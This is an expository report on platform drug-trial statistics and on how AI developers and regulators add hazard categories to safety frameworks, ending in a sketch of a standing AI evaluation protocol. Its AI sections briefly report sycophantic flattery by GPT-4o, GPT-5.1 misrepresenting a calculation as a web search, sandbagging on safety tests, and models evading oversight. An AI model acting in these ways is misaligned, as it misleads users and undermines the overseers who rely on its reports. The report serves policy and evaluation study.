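Once a new arm has approval, investigators must decide which control patients to compare it with. A platform trial may have been recruiting controls for years before the new arm opens, and using all of them would make the comparison more precise. But earlier patients may have received different care or had a different form of the disease than those joining now.

Suppose a platform trial assigns 200 people a year to its control arm. In the first year, 40% of the controls die. Hospitals then improve their care, and 30% of the second year's controls die. A useless drug enters at the start of the second year, and 30% of its 200 patients die. If the investigators pool the controls from both years, the control death rate is 35%, and the drug appears to reduce the death rate by five percentage points.

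A time trend is a change in outcomes that the treatment under study did not cause. Recruiting more people does not remove the bias and makes a wrong conclusion more likely. In this example, a test designed to find a false benefit 2.5% of the time would find one about 24% of the time. With 1,000 controls a year and 1,000 people on the drug, the rate would be about 80%. If deaths were rising instead, pooling could hide a real benefit.

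### Three ways to handle earlier controls

The simplest remedy is to compare the new drug only with concurrent controls, meaning control patients who could have been assigned to it when they enrolled. In the example, 30% of them died, the same as on the drug. This relies only on randomisation, but it leaves out the 200 earlier patients, who are non-concurrent controls.

*Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2026) points out that even concurrent controls can mislead if the odds of being assigned to each arm change while the drug is in the trial. Suppose 100 people join each arm while the death rate is 40%, and then 100 join the drug arm and 200 join the control arm after the rate falls to 30%. If the drug had no effect, 35% of the drug arm would die, compared with 33% of the control arm. Analysts avoid this bias by comparing the arms within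 each period and then averaging the results.

A second remedy keeps the earlier controls but adjusts them for the time trend, using another drug that was in the trial throughout. Suppose deaths on drug A fell from 32% in the first year to 22% in the second. Analysts take this ten-point fall as an estimate of the trend and subtract it from the earlier control rate, which brings 40% down to 30%. They then combine the two years:

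control estimate = (1 − *w*) × (concurrent rate) + *w* × (earlier rate + change on drug A)

*w* = (1/*c*₂) / (1/*c*₁ + 1/*c*₂ + 1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂)

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the numbers of controls in the two years, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the numbers on drug A. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig, 2025) gives this formula for a trial with two drugs. When the four groups are the same size, *w* is a quarter. The earlier controls count for less than the concurrent ones because the estimate of the trend is uncertain.

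The third approach, a Bayesian model called the Time Machine, divides the trial into short intervals and uses all the arms to estimate how outcomes changed from one interval to the next. It assumes that these changes are fairly smooth. If 30% of controls died in the latest quarter and 32% in the one before, the model's initial estimate for the quarter before that is about 34%, which is then adjusted to fit the data. *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, König and colleagues, 2022) notes that the Time Machine and another method, network meta-analysis, both use data from every arm to correct the earlier controls.

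Period adjustment cannot use the earlier controls if drug A leaves before the new drug enters, because no other arm then spans the two periods. The Time Machine can still get some information from them, because it assumes that trends are smooth. But a sudden change, such as the arrival of an effective treatment, could bias its estimates.

### When time trends differ between arms

Period adjustment and the Time Machine both assume the trend is the same in every arm. This assumption can fail if the improvement in care has the same effect as one of the drugs. Suppose drug A reduces inflammation, and in the second year hospitals start giving all patients another anti-inflammatory drug. Control deaths fall from 40% to 30%, but deaths on drug A fall only from 32% to 30%, because those patients already had most of the benefit. Analysts would then estimate a trend of two points instead of ten.

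The table shows what happens to the comparison with the useless new drug. Variances are approximate and scaled so that the variance with only concurrent controls is 100.

| Controls used | False benefit if drug A has the same trend | False benefit if drug A's deaths fall by two points | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent only | 0 points | 0 points | 100 |
| Both years, pooled | 5 points | 5 points | 75 |
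| Both years, adjusted for period | 0 points | 2 points | 88 |

Adjustment removes more than half the bias even when its assumption is badly wrong, but it loses half the precision that pooling would have gained.

The assumption also depends on how analysts measure the trend. A fall in the death rate from 40% to 30% is a drop of ten percentage points, or of a quarter. If a drug has a 20% death rate in the first year, the same drop in percentage points implies 10% in the second year, while the same proportional drop implies 15%. The trend here cannot be equal on both scales, so analysts have to choose the right one.

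*Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on simulated trials with 250 people on each drug. Analyzing concurrent controls alone gave 80% power. When every arm had the same trend, pooling had the highest power but produced too many false positives, and more of them as arms entered further apart. Period adjustment kept false positives at the planned rate and had more power than concurrent controls alone.

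The Time Machine's performance depended on how large a change between intervals the statisticians assumed. When they allowed for large changes, it performed much like period adjustment. When they assumed small ones, it had more power but gave too many false positives if outcomes were improving strongly. It also gave too many false positives in some trials with sudden jumps at irregular intervals, even though the trend was the same in every arm.

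When earlier arms had different trends from the control, both methods gave too many false positives. The problem was worse when two earlier arms differed rather than one, and when outcomes changed in steps. In simulated trials of ten drugs whose trends varied randomly around the control's, the differences averaged out and period adjustment worked again. But a change in standard care could affect several similar drugs in the same way, and then the differences would not average out.

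Analysts can fit a separate time trend for each arm. Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025) report in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* that this controls false positives but loses the extra power that the earlier controls were included to provide. They prefer period adjustment when outcomes change suddenly, but found that smooth curves can have more power when the change is gradual.

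Dropping arms early causes another bias, even when there is no time trend. Suppose investigators use a rule like STAMPEDE's first hurdle and drop drug A after the first year if it is doing worse than the control. If A is useless, it stays in the trial only when its patients happen to do better than the controls, often because the controls were unlucky. The next drug then looks better than it is when compared with those controls. If A is dropped, analysts don't use the earlier controls, so the lucky control groups are left out and can't offset the unlucky ones.

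In *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, Krotka and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this bias. With 150 people per arm in each period and an ineffective drug A that stays in the trial, the bias is about 7% of the effect the trial was designed to detect. That would raise the false-positive rate from 2.5% to a little under 4%. Dropping drug A early for success has the opposite effect. In their simulations, subtracting an estimate of the bias largely solved the problem and kept some of the extra power. Their correction covers only two drugs, and a platform with several would probably need its own simulations. STAMPEDE's abiraterone comparison avoided the problem by using only concurrent controls.

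### Whether the extra precision is worth it

The FDA says the main comparison should generally use only concurrently eligible controls, who enrolled while the drug was available and met its entry conditions. It argues that time trends can bias results even after analysts try to adjust for them, and that sharing concurrent controls already means a trial needs many fewer participants. In its 2022 concept paper, the EMA similarly described non-concurrent controls as a common but not necessary feature of platform trials.

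Statisticians who favour using earlier controls reply that more precision can be worth a small bias. With 200 people per group, as in the opening example, simply pooling earlier and concurrent controls gives a smaller typical error than using concurrent controls alone if the control death rate has changed by less than about 4.5 points. But pooling still produces too many false positives. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* (Lee, Brown and colleagues, 2021) therefore considers earlier controls more suitable for exploratory work than for trials that must strictly limit false positives.

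The FDA allows similar rare exceptions, such as early exploratory trials and rare diseases with too few patients. It wants sponsors to agree on the use of earlier controls before the trial starts, so that nobody can add them after seeing the current controls do unexpectedly well or badly. It also asks how much time separates the earlier controls from the new drug, and whether the result holds with concurrent controls alone.

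Recent theoretical work strengthens the case for the FDA's preference. *Identification and estimation of causal effects using non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2024) considers doubly robust methods, which combine a model of patients' outcomes with a model of how patients were assigned to treatment. In large trials, these methods give the right answer if either model is correct. If a drug is available to everyone after a certain date and to nobody before it, earlier controls add no precision to these methods in large trials. Earlier controls help only methods that need the outcome model to be correct. D'Alessandro, Adhikari and Santacatterina (2026), in *Causal Survival Analysis in Platform Trials with Non-Concurrent Controls*, reach the same conclusion for outcomes such as time to recovery. They recommend using only concurrent controls and adjusting for patients' characteristics,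 which can improve precision without assuming anything about earlier controls.

Period adjustment can still work, but its extra precision comes from an assumption about trends that investigators have to defend. For a large trial that will decide whether a drug goes on sale, an eighth less variance seems a small gain for the risk that the assumption is wrong.

I-SPY 2's investigators compared their first five drug arms with concurrent controls. In September 2013, the FDA approved pertuzumab for early HER2-positive breast cancer. According to *Ganitumab and metformin plus standard neoadjuvant therapy in stage 2/3 breast cancer*, the investigators and the data monitoring committee dropped the HER2-positive control arm in early 2014 because it did not include pertuzumab. Later analyses included earlier controls and adjusted for time trends.

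*Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer* (Clark, Yau and colleagues, 2021) shows how heavily some comparisons depended on earlier patients. The new combination of pertuzumab and T-DM1, an antibody that carries chemotherapy, entered the trial in June 2013. The paper compares 52 women on it with 31 controls, but the trial already had 22 HER2-positive controls when recruitment to neratinib ended in January 2013. So about two-thirds of the comparison group had joined before the new arm opened. The estimated response rate was 55% on the combination and 25% on the control. A time trend alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but a five-point gap would have been much harder to interpret.

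REMAP-CAP's investigators compare only patients who could have received either treatment, but they still adjust for time. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* reports that the trial's design uses 13-week blocks for this, although the COVID-19 analyses used two-week periods. The method links neighbouring periods, as *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* explains, so the estimate for a period with few patients also uses data from the periods next to it. Changing the odds of assignment during a trial makes this adjustment more important, but none of the completed trials in the review of adaptive randomisation had made it.

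### Testing many drugs

A platform trial that tests enough useless drugs will eventually produce a false positive. If investigators test three useless drugs in separate trials, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The expected number is 3 × 0.05, or 0.15.

A shared control doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it makes them more likely to occur together because all three tests depend on the same control results. The table gives the probabilities for one-sided tests with arms of equal size.

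| False positives among three useless drugs | Separate controls | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| One | 13.5% | 9.2% |
| Two | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Three | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Expected number | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A shared control arm makes at least one false positive less likely, but it makes three together about 40 times more likely. Enlarging the control arm reduces this clustering because its results then vary less by chance.

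Statisticians can correct for multiple tests by making each one stricter. The FDA does not usually ask for this when a platform tests different drugs. It reasons that companies would otherwise test the drugs in separate trials, where nobody would expect a correction, and that the expected number of false positives is the same either way. It makes an exception for closely related treatments, such as several doses or formulations of one drug. Combination products may also need special consideration, and tests of several outcomes for one drug need correction as they would in any trial.

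Supporters of correcting for multiple tests want to limit the chance of announcing even one false winner across the whole platform. They argue that this might be a reasonable expectation of the organisers, who choose the drugs, run the tests and announce the winners. They also worry that several useless drugs could come into use together if their shared control group did unusually badly by chance.

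But the organisers do not know at the start how many drugs they will test. If STAMPEDE's investigators had divided a 2.5% error rate equally among ten questions, the power of a comparison would have fallen from 90% to 67% unless they recruited more men. Lee and colleagues describe newer methods that do not require investigators to know the number of tests in advance. Each failed test reduces the error permitted for later tests, and each success increases it. These methods limit the expected share of false positives among the drugs declared successful, a standard that regulators had not broadly accepted when Lee and colleagues wrote.

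The FDA's position seems right for unrelated drugs. A company's drug should not face a stricter test because a competitor joined the same platform. But the average of 0.15 doesn't show the clustering, which the FDA asks sponsors to consider when judging how persuasive the results are. When several drugs succeed against the same control group, reviewers should check whether that group did unusually badly before treating the results as independent successes.

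### When one result reveals another

The timing of one drug's final analysis can hint at how another drug is doing, and published figures can reveal it. Suppose a company testing drug B does not know who is receiving it, but knows that 100 of the 400 people receiving either drug B or the shared control have died. The investigators then publish results for drug A, which show that 60 of the 200 controls died. The company can subtract to find that 40 of the 200 people on drug B died, or 20%, compared with 30% of the controls.

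If the two drugs share only some of their controls, the calculation gives an estimate instead of an exact answer. Either figure might lead the company to change how it runs the rest of the trial. The FDA therefore advises limiting access to combined figures when investigators are about to publish results for a drug that shares a control group with another.

Adjusting the trial's size can also leak information about the results. Investigators sometimes use the combined event rate to recalculate how many people they need, without looking at each arm separately. If they do this for each drug together with the shared control, differences between the new enrollment targets can indicate which drug is doing better. Combining all the arms hides these differences but gives a less accurate target for each drug.

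Publishing the control group's results can cause problems for the remaining comparisons even if nobody works out how another drug is doing. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a control group does unexpectedly well or badly, perhaps by chance, and investigators respond by changing the size of those comparisons. Investigators can avoid some of these problems by setting the rules for such changes beforehand. They can also withhold results, as STAMPEDE's team did for one of the celecoxib arms. In the United States, sponsors can ask for more time to post results on the public trials register. But a delay may hold back findings that could already help patients.

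### When a winning drug becomes the control

When a winning drug becomes the new control, the remaining comparisons may need many more patients. Suppose 30% of patients die on the old control, 20% on the winning drug and 15% on a drug still in the trial. Showing that this last drug is better than the winning drug takes about eight times as many patients as showing that it is better than the old control.

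Among the HER2-positive arms of I-SPY 2, for example, the combination of paclitaxel, trastuzumab and pertuzumab graduated with an estimated response rate of 56% and became the new control. T-DM1 with pertuzumab, at 55%, had done much better than the old control but looked no better than the new one. Patients had joined the two arms over the same period, so this comparison was less exposed to time trends than the one with the old control.

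Keeping data from before the change can also put the remaining drugs at a disadvantage, because a drug that becomes the control has usually had good results, partly through luck, which make it harder to beat. In *Design of platform trials with a change in the control treatment arm*, Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues (2023) compared keeping all the concurrent data with starting afresh after the change. They used the design of an HIV trial with three treatment arms, two stages and 43 people per arm in each stage.

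Keeping the old data lowered a remaining treatment's chance of beating the new control by up to 52.6 percentage points, or up to 39.8 points for a treatment that joined one stage later. But when all the treatments started together, it lowered the trial's chance of finding the best treatment at some point by at most 1.7 points, because the best one usually became the control first. Discarding the old data raised the risk of wrongly replacing the new control with a worse treatment, but only from at most 0.01% to 1.15%.

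These results assume that the investigators keep their original stopping thresholds. Keeping the old data can help in some designs, such as when a late treatment has only one analysis. If investigators would discard most of the old data anyway, Greenstreet and colleagues suggest considering a new trial. A new trial would let investigators reconsider the question, the patients and the doses, but they would have to write a new protocol and set the trial up again.

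## How AI evaluation frameworks have added hazard categories so far

Companies that build the most capable AI models already have safety frameworks, standing plans to which they can add new hazards. Each framework names severe harms that the company's models might cause or help someone cause. For each hazard, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious. It tests its models against the threshold and specifies a response if one reaches it, such as stronger safeguards before release or a halt to development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. All twelve provide for updates, and eight set conditions for halting development.

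A regulator and an ethics committee must approve a new arm in a drug trial before it opens, whereas an AI company can usually add or remove a hazard category without anyone else's approval.

### OpenAI: tracked and research categories

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025 and was still applying it in September 2026. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tests for these before each major release.

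Each tracked category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with "High" capability would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. It needs strong safeguards before release. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during training.

To become a tracked category, a hazard must meet five criteria.

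| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to lead to severe harm. |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm. |
| Severe | The harm could reach the scale in OpenAI's definition. |
| Net new | The same harm was not possible, at that scale or cost or by that kind of attacker, with the tools of about 2021. |
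| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it. |

The second criterion is the hardest for a newly discovered hazard to meet, because nobody has yet had time to build a test. OpenAI can put such a hazard in a research category instead. It then works out how the harm might happen, develops tests and publishes summaries of its findings where it can. The five research categories include nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

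OpenAI has written down a possible next step for some of these research categories. If a model became able to survive, copy itself and gather resources in ways that caused severe harm, the company would turn that research category into a tracked one. This is the closest the framework comes to planning a specific future addition, and it was possible only because OpenAI had already thought of the hazard.

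OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee decides, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group may consult outside experts but does not have to.

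OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and can revise the tracked categories sooner if it learns something significant. Urgent reports can go to the group on a fast track, though OpenAI sets no time limit for it. The fast track speeds up the response to a risk, but OpenAI does not explain how it would produce a threshold or a test for a new category as quickly.

The 2025 revision both added and removed categories. The original December 2023 framework tracked persuasion and "model autonomy". OpenAI split autonomy into three parts, tracking the one on AI research and moving the other two to the research list. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information.

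OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with them through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

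That may be a sensible division of work. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and removed the category in the same revision, and no outside body had to agree to either. Review matters more for removing a hazard category than for adding one, because removal takes away a check and addition mostly adds one. This differs from a drug trial, where a new arm exposes patients to a new risk and should be reviewed first. OpenAI uses the same procedure for adding and removing categories.

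### Sycophancy: a problem with no test

Ten days after publishing the revised framework, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, on 28 April 2025.

OpenAI described what had gone wrong in a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The new version had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers who tried it by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its pre-launch tests included none of that work. The company therefore had to weigh good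 test results against concerns that nobody had measured, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It began adding sycophancy tests and said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even without numerical evidence. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try updates early. When GPT-5 came out that August, OpenAI published its sycophancy scores. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, on a scale where lower is better. OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm, and in October it said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models.

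These are new hazard categories in the ordinary sense, but they did not go through the *Preparedness Framework*. Sycophancy would probably not have met its criteria, because the harm builds up over many conversations and OpenAI could limit it by withdrawing the update.

The company could act quickly because it did not have to show that flattery might injure thousands of people before testing for it. But the public framework does not specify who may add such a launch test, what evidence they need or who may later remove it. The most useful part of the response may have been letting testers' judgement block a release, since the next problem may again be one that no existing test measures.

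### The pause in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had slowed its work on larger models. It had paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to a security incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It said it now needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

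OpenAI's framework had tracked cyberattacks as a category since its first version and already defined the threshold for Critical capability, but it did not specify the safeguards a model at that level would need. The April 2025 version required staff to halt development of such a model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the document before any model got that far. OpenAI was still linking to that version on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold.

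When no response has been written, an instruction to halt is a reasonable substitute because it gives developers time to work one out. But a halt holds up work, and OpenAI had to define stricter security requirements while deciding which work could resume under them. By mid-August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, while much of the other work remained paused.

OpenAI has since begun to fill some of these gaps. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for investigating and disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour, with six reports from the previous six months. Such reports could provide evidence for a new hazard category before anyone has defined it. Twelve days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before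 continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and said it was preparing a framework for this.

Outside review has grown too. In November four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, began work inside OpenAI, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are to evaluate how well its models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. This is a much closer look than outsiders have usually had, but it does not in itself give them a say over which hazards the framework covers.

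### Google DeepMind: from research to an exploratory level

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction on manipulation. In April 2024, its researchers El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues published *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which distinguished the ways a model might manipulate someone, such as exploiting emotions or creating false trust. The company's first framework, published in May 2024, had no manipulation category.

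The third version, published on 22 September 2025, added a hazard category, with a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so add to the risk of harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition built on the company's earlier research into what drives manipulation by AI.

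Google DeepMind labelled the new level "exploratory". The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps that label and warns that research is at an early stage and that the definition may change substantially. OpenAI keeps its research categories off its main list until a good test exists, whereas Google DeepMind adds a hazard to its main list provisionally. This means the hazard already has a threshold and a recommended level of security while it is provisional. However, a threshold based on "substantially" changing beliefs leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever interprets the results.

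On 17 April 2026, version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, so that staff can notice and assess a danger earlier. There are two so far. They differ from OpenAI's tracked categories, despite the similar name.

| Tracked capability level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm |
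| Stealth and situational awareness | Understand its surroundings and avoid basic oversight well enough that staff cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |

The second developed from another exploratory entry, a set of provisional levels in an earlier version of the framework for models that begin to reason deceptively. In version 3.1 the company merged that area with its AI research category and gave it a tracked level, with regular risk assessments for any model that reaches it. Manipulation has no tracked level yet.

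Google DeepMind is less specific than OpenAI about how it adds hazard categories. Staff consider a model's abilities and tendencies, the company's own lists of risks, and internal and outside research, then judge which risks could be significant or severe. The framework has no checklist like OpenAI's five criteria and does not name who may propose a category. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each new version of the framework. The company may consult outside experts and governments but does not need their approval.

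The company promises to review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. In practice, new versions have appeared every seven to nine months. The company also tests successive versions of a model during development, so it could notice a new hazard before release. But a test for manipulation will not reveal a different kind of hazard, and the framework sets no deadline for adding a category after a new hazard is found.

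### Anthropic: the board and a trust

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. The decision is further removed from management than at OpenAI, where the chief executive makes it and the board may step in afterwards, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

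The 2024 version also had an intermediate status for hazards. It listed cyberattacks as a capability to investigate with outside experts but set no formal threshold for them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Regular reports let the company discuss a new danger publicly before setting a threshold for it, and let reviewers point out dangers the company has missed.

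### The EU Code: four named risks and a duty to look for more

Since July 2025, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has given companies an outside list of hazards to work from. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks with large effects across the EU.

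Companies that sign this chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They must also look for other risks. For each model, the company lists possible risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decides which could be systemic. It must consider what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

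A scientific panel of independent experts can raise a new hazard by alerting the AI Office to a suspected systemic risk, and companies have to take account of what the office then tells them. The company still decides whether to add the risk to the framework. The Code also calls for qualified independent evaluators in model tests, with exceptions such as when a model is no riskier than one already assessed.

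A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. It records each change and the reason for it. The company must give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it, so the regulator learns of a change after it is confirmed and does not approve it beforehand. In American drug trials, by contrast, sponsors notify the FDA before a new substudy starts.

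Once the AI Office has the document, the Commission can demand information, evaluate models, require companies to reduce a risk and impose fines. It has had these powers since August 2026. A company that ignored an obvious hazard could therefore face enforcement later, although people might already be using the model by then.

The Code has already affected which hazards companies list. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian requirements. It covers the Code's four risks, including manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its main framework 13 months earlier, where it was called "persuasion". Google DeepMind had added a manipulation level about ten weeks after the Code appeared. Flynn and colleagues attribute this to the company's research, but the Code may have influenced the timing.

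However, OpenAI named manipulation as a hazard without setting a test for it. Its new document sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. That argument is fair for organised propaganda campaigns, which depend on who is using a model and how, but less convincing for a model that manipulates its users in private conversation, because testers could look for that before release.

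The second document is more precise about how a change happens. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leaders and five named officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose changes. Legal staff run the process. A board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary see any major update, and the company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. It is less clear who now does the preparedness work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company disputes.

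### AILuminate: a fixed list for comparing models

Company frameworks differ in their hazards, thresholds and tests, so their results are hard to compare. MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, designed AILuminate to allow comparison. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests how chatbots respond to 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice on subjects such as health. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

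The overall grade depends mainly on how a model compares with a reference system based on openly available models. A model earns "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many unacceptable responses as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a model that fails on 0.8% gets "Very Good" and one that fails on 7% gets "Poor".

These comparisons would become unreliable if MLCommons added a category whenever somebody noticed a new hazard. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts in the existing 12 categories, and MLCommons adds a thirteenth of the same size, on which the model fails 14% of the time. The overall failure rate doubles to (12 × 1% + 14%) / 13, or 2%, although the model has not changed. Comparing that rate with those of last year's models would be as misleading as comparing patients on a new drug with patients treated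 in a period when care was different. For a fair comparison, testers would have to run the older models and the reference on the new prompts too.

MLCommons therefore changes the list by issuing a new version. Its working group includes academics, civil society groups and AI companies, so no developer chooses the categories alone, but some members work for companies whose models the benchmark grades. For each new category, the group has to define what counts as an unacceptable response, write prompts and check that its automated graders can recognise failures. The trial version of April 2024 had 13 categories but tests for only seven. Version 1.0 had tests for all 12 categories on its revised list, which does not include sycophancy.

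### How quickly the lists have changed

| Change | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds sycophancy tests | Release of the faulty update, April 2025 | First published scores for a new model, August 2025 | 3½ months |
| MLCommons goes from seven tested categories to 12 | Trial version, April 2024 | Version 1.0, December 2024 | 8 months |
| OpenAI lists manipulation again | Removal of persuasion, April 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | 13 months |
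| Google DeepMind gives misalignment a tracked level | Exploratory levels, February 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | 14 months |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation | Research on its mechanisms, April 2024 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | 17 months |

The times are only roughly comparable because their starting points differ. Sycophancy was added fastest, partly because millions of people had already seen the problem and partly because OpenAI could change its launch tests without revising its framework. Each of the slower additions came in a new document or a new version of an existing one.

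A new version need not take a year. RECOVERY's investigators reached version 10 of their protocol seven months after the first, even though they needed outside approval. But they were working in an emergency, and they judged each new drug by an outcome they were already measuring. Google DeepMind's researchers had to define manipulation and work out how to measure it before they could set a threshold.

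## Could a standing AI evaluation protocol take in a hazard found during training?

A standing protocol for AI evaluation would set the common rules once. When testers found a new hazard, they would need to write only the section covering it, and reviewers would need to check only that section. Several parts of such a scheme already exist.

### Existing proposals

The closest AI counterpart to a platform trial tests software for reviewing medical research. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out a master protocol for comparing AI tools with people who do the same work unaided. According to Cochrane, the research network behind it, the study will start with two tools and about 15 reviews. Five more tools are on a reserve list, and the investigators can drop a tool after an interim analysis. There was no agreed standard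 for how good such a tool needs to be, so the team based some of its thresholds on a survey of researchers and on expert advice. The study uses the same measures for every tool, such as accuracy and time taken, so it can add a new one much as RECOVERY added a new drug.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI that addresses new hazards more directly. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. Staff add the important ones to the list, write grading instructions for each, and freeze those instructions before estimating how often the behaviour will occur. After release, they apply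 the same instructions to real conversations to check the estimates.

GPT-5.1 showed a new behaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking, in which it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. When the researchers later tried the audit on simulated conversations, they concluded that it would have found the behaviour before release. This is a single, fairly common behaviour found with hindsight, but it suggests that testers can sometimes add a category before a model is released.

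Neither project is a master protocol for hazards. The mapping, admission rules and worked example below are new. They draw on these proposals and the drug trials, and nobody has tried them in practice.

### Matching the parts

| Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Master protocol | Standing rules on access, testing standards, analysis and reporting |
| Arm | Model version |
| Control arm | Reference model |
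| Basket or domain | Hazard category |
| Appendix | Evaluation module |
| Data monitoring committee | Independent reviewers who can see results and keep a hold in place |

Hazard categories are more like REMAP-CAP's domains than like baskets, because a model can go through every module, much as a patient can join several domains. Testers also do not need to randomise, because they can give every model the same prompts.

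The analogy between adding a drug and adding a hazard is weakest on outcomes. RECOVERY's investigators judged each new drug by deaths, but testers who add a hazard category have to decide what to count, how to recognise it and how much of it is too much. A new hazard is therefore more like an unexpected side effect of a drug already in the trial than like a new drug. But doctors usually know how to diagnose a side effect such as an abnormal heart rhythm, while AI testers may also have to devise a way to detect the hazard.

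Four assumptions are therefore important. Testers must be able to agree on the common rules before they know the hazard, and then build a valid module before release. Reviewers must be able to judge that module faster than a whole plan. The developer must not be able to use the rules for admitting a hazard to delay or weaken the test.

### What testers can agree before they know the hazard

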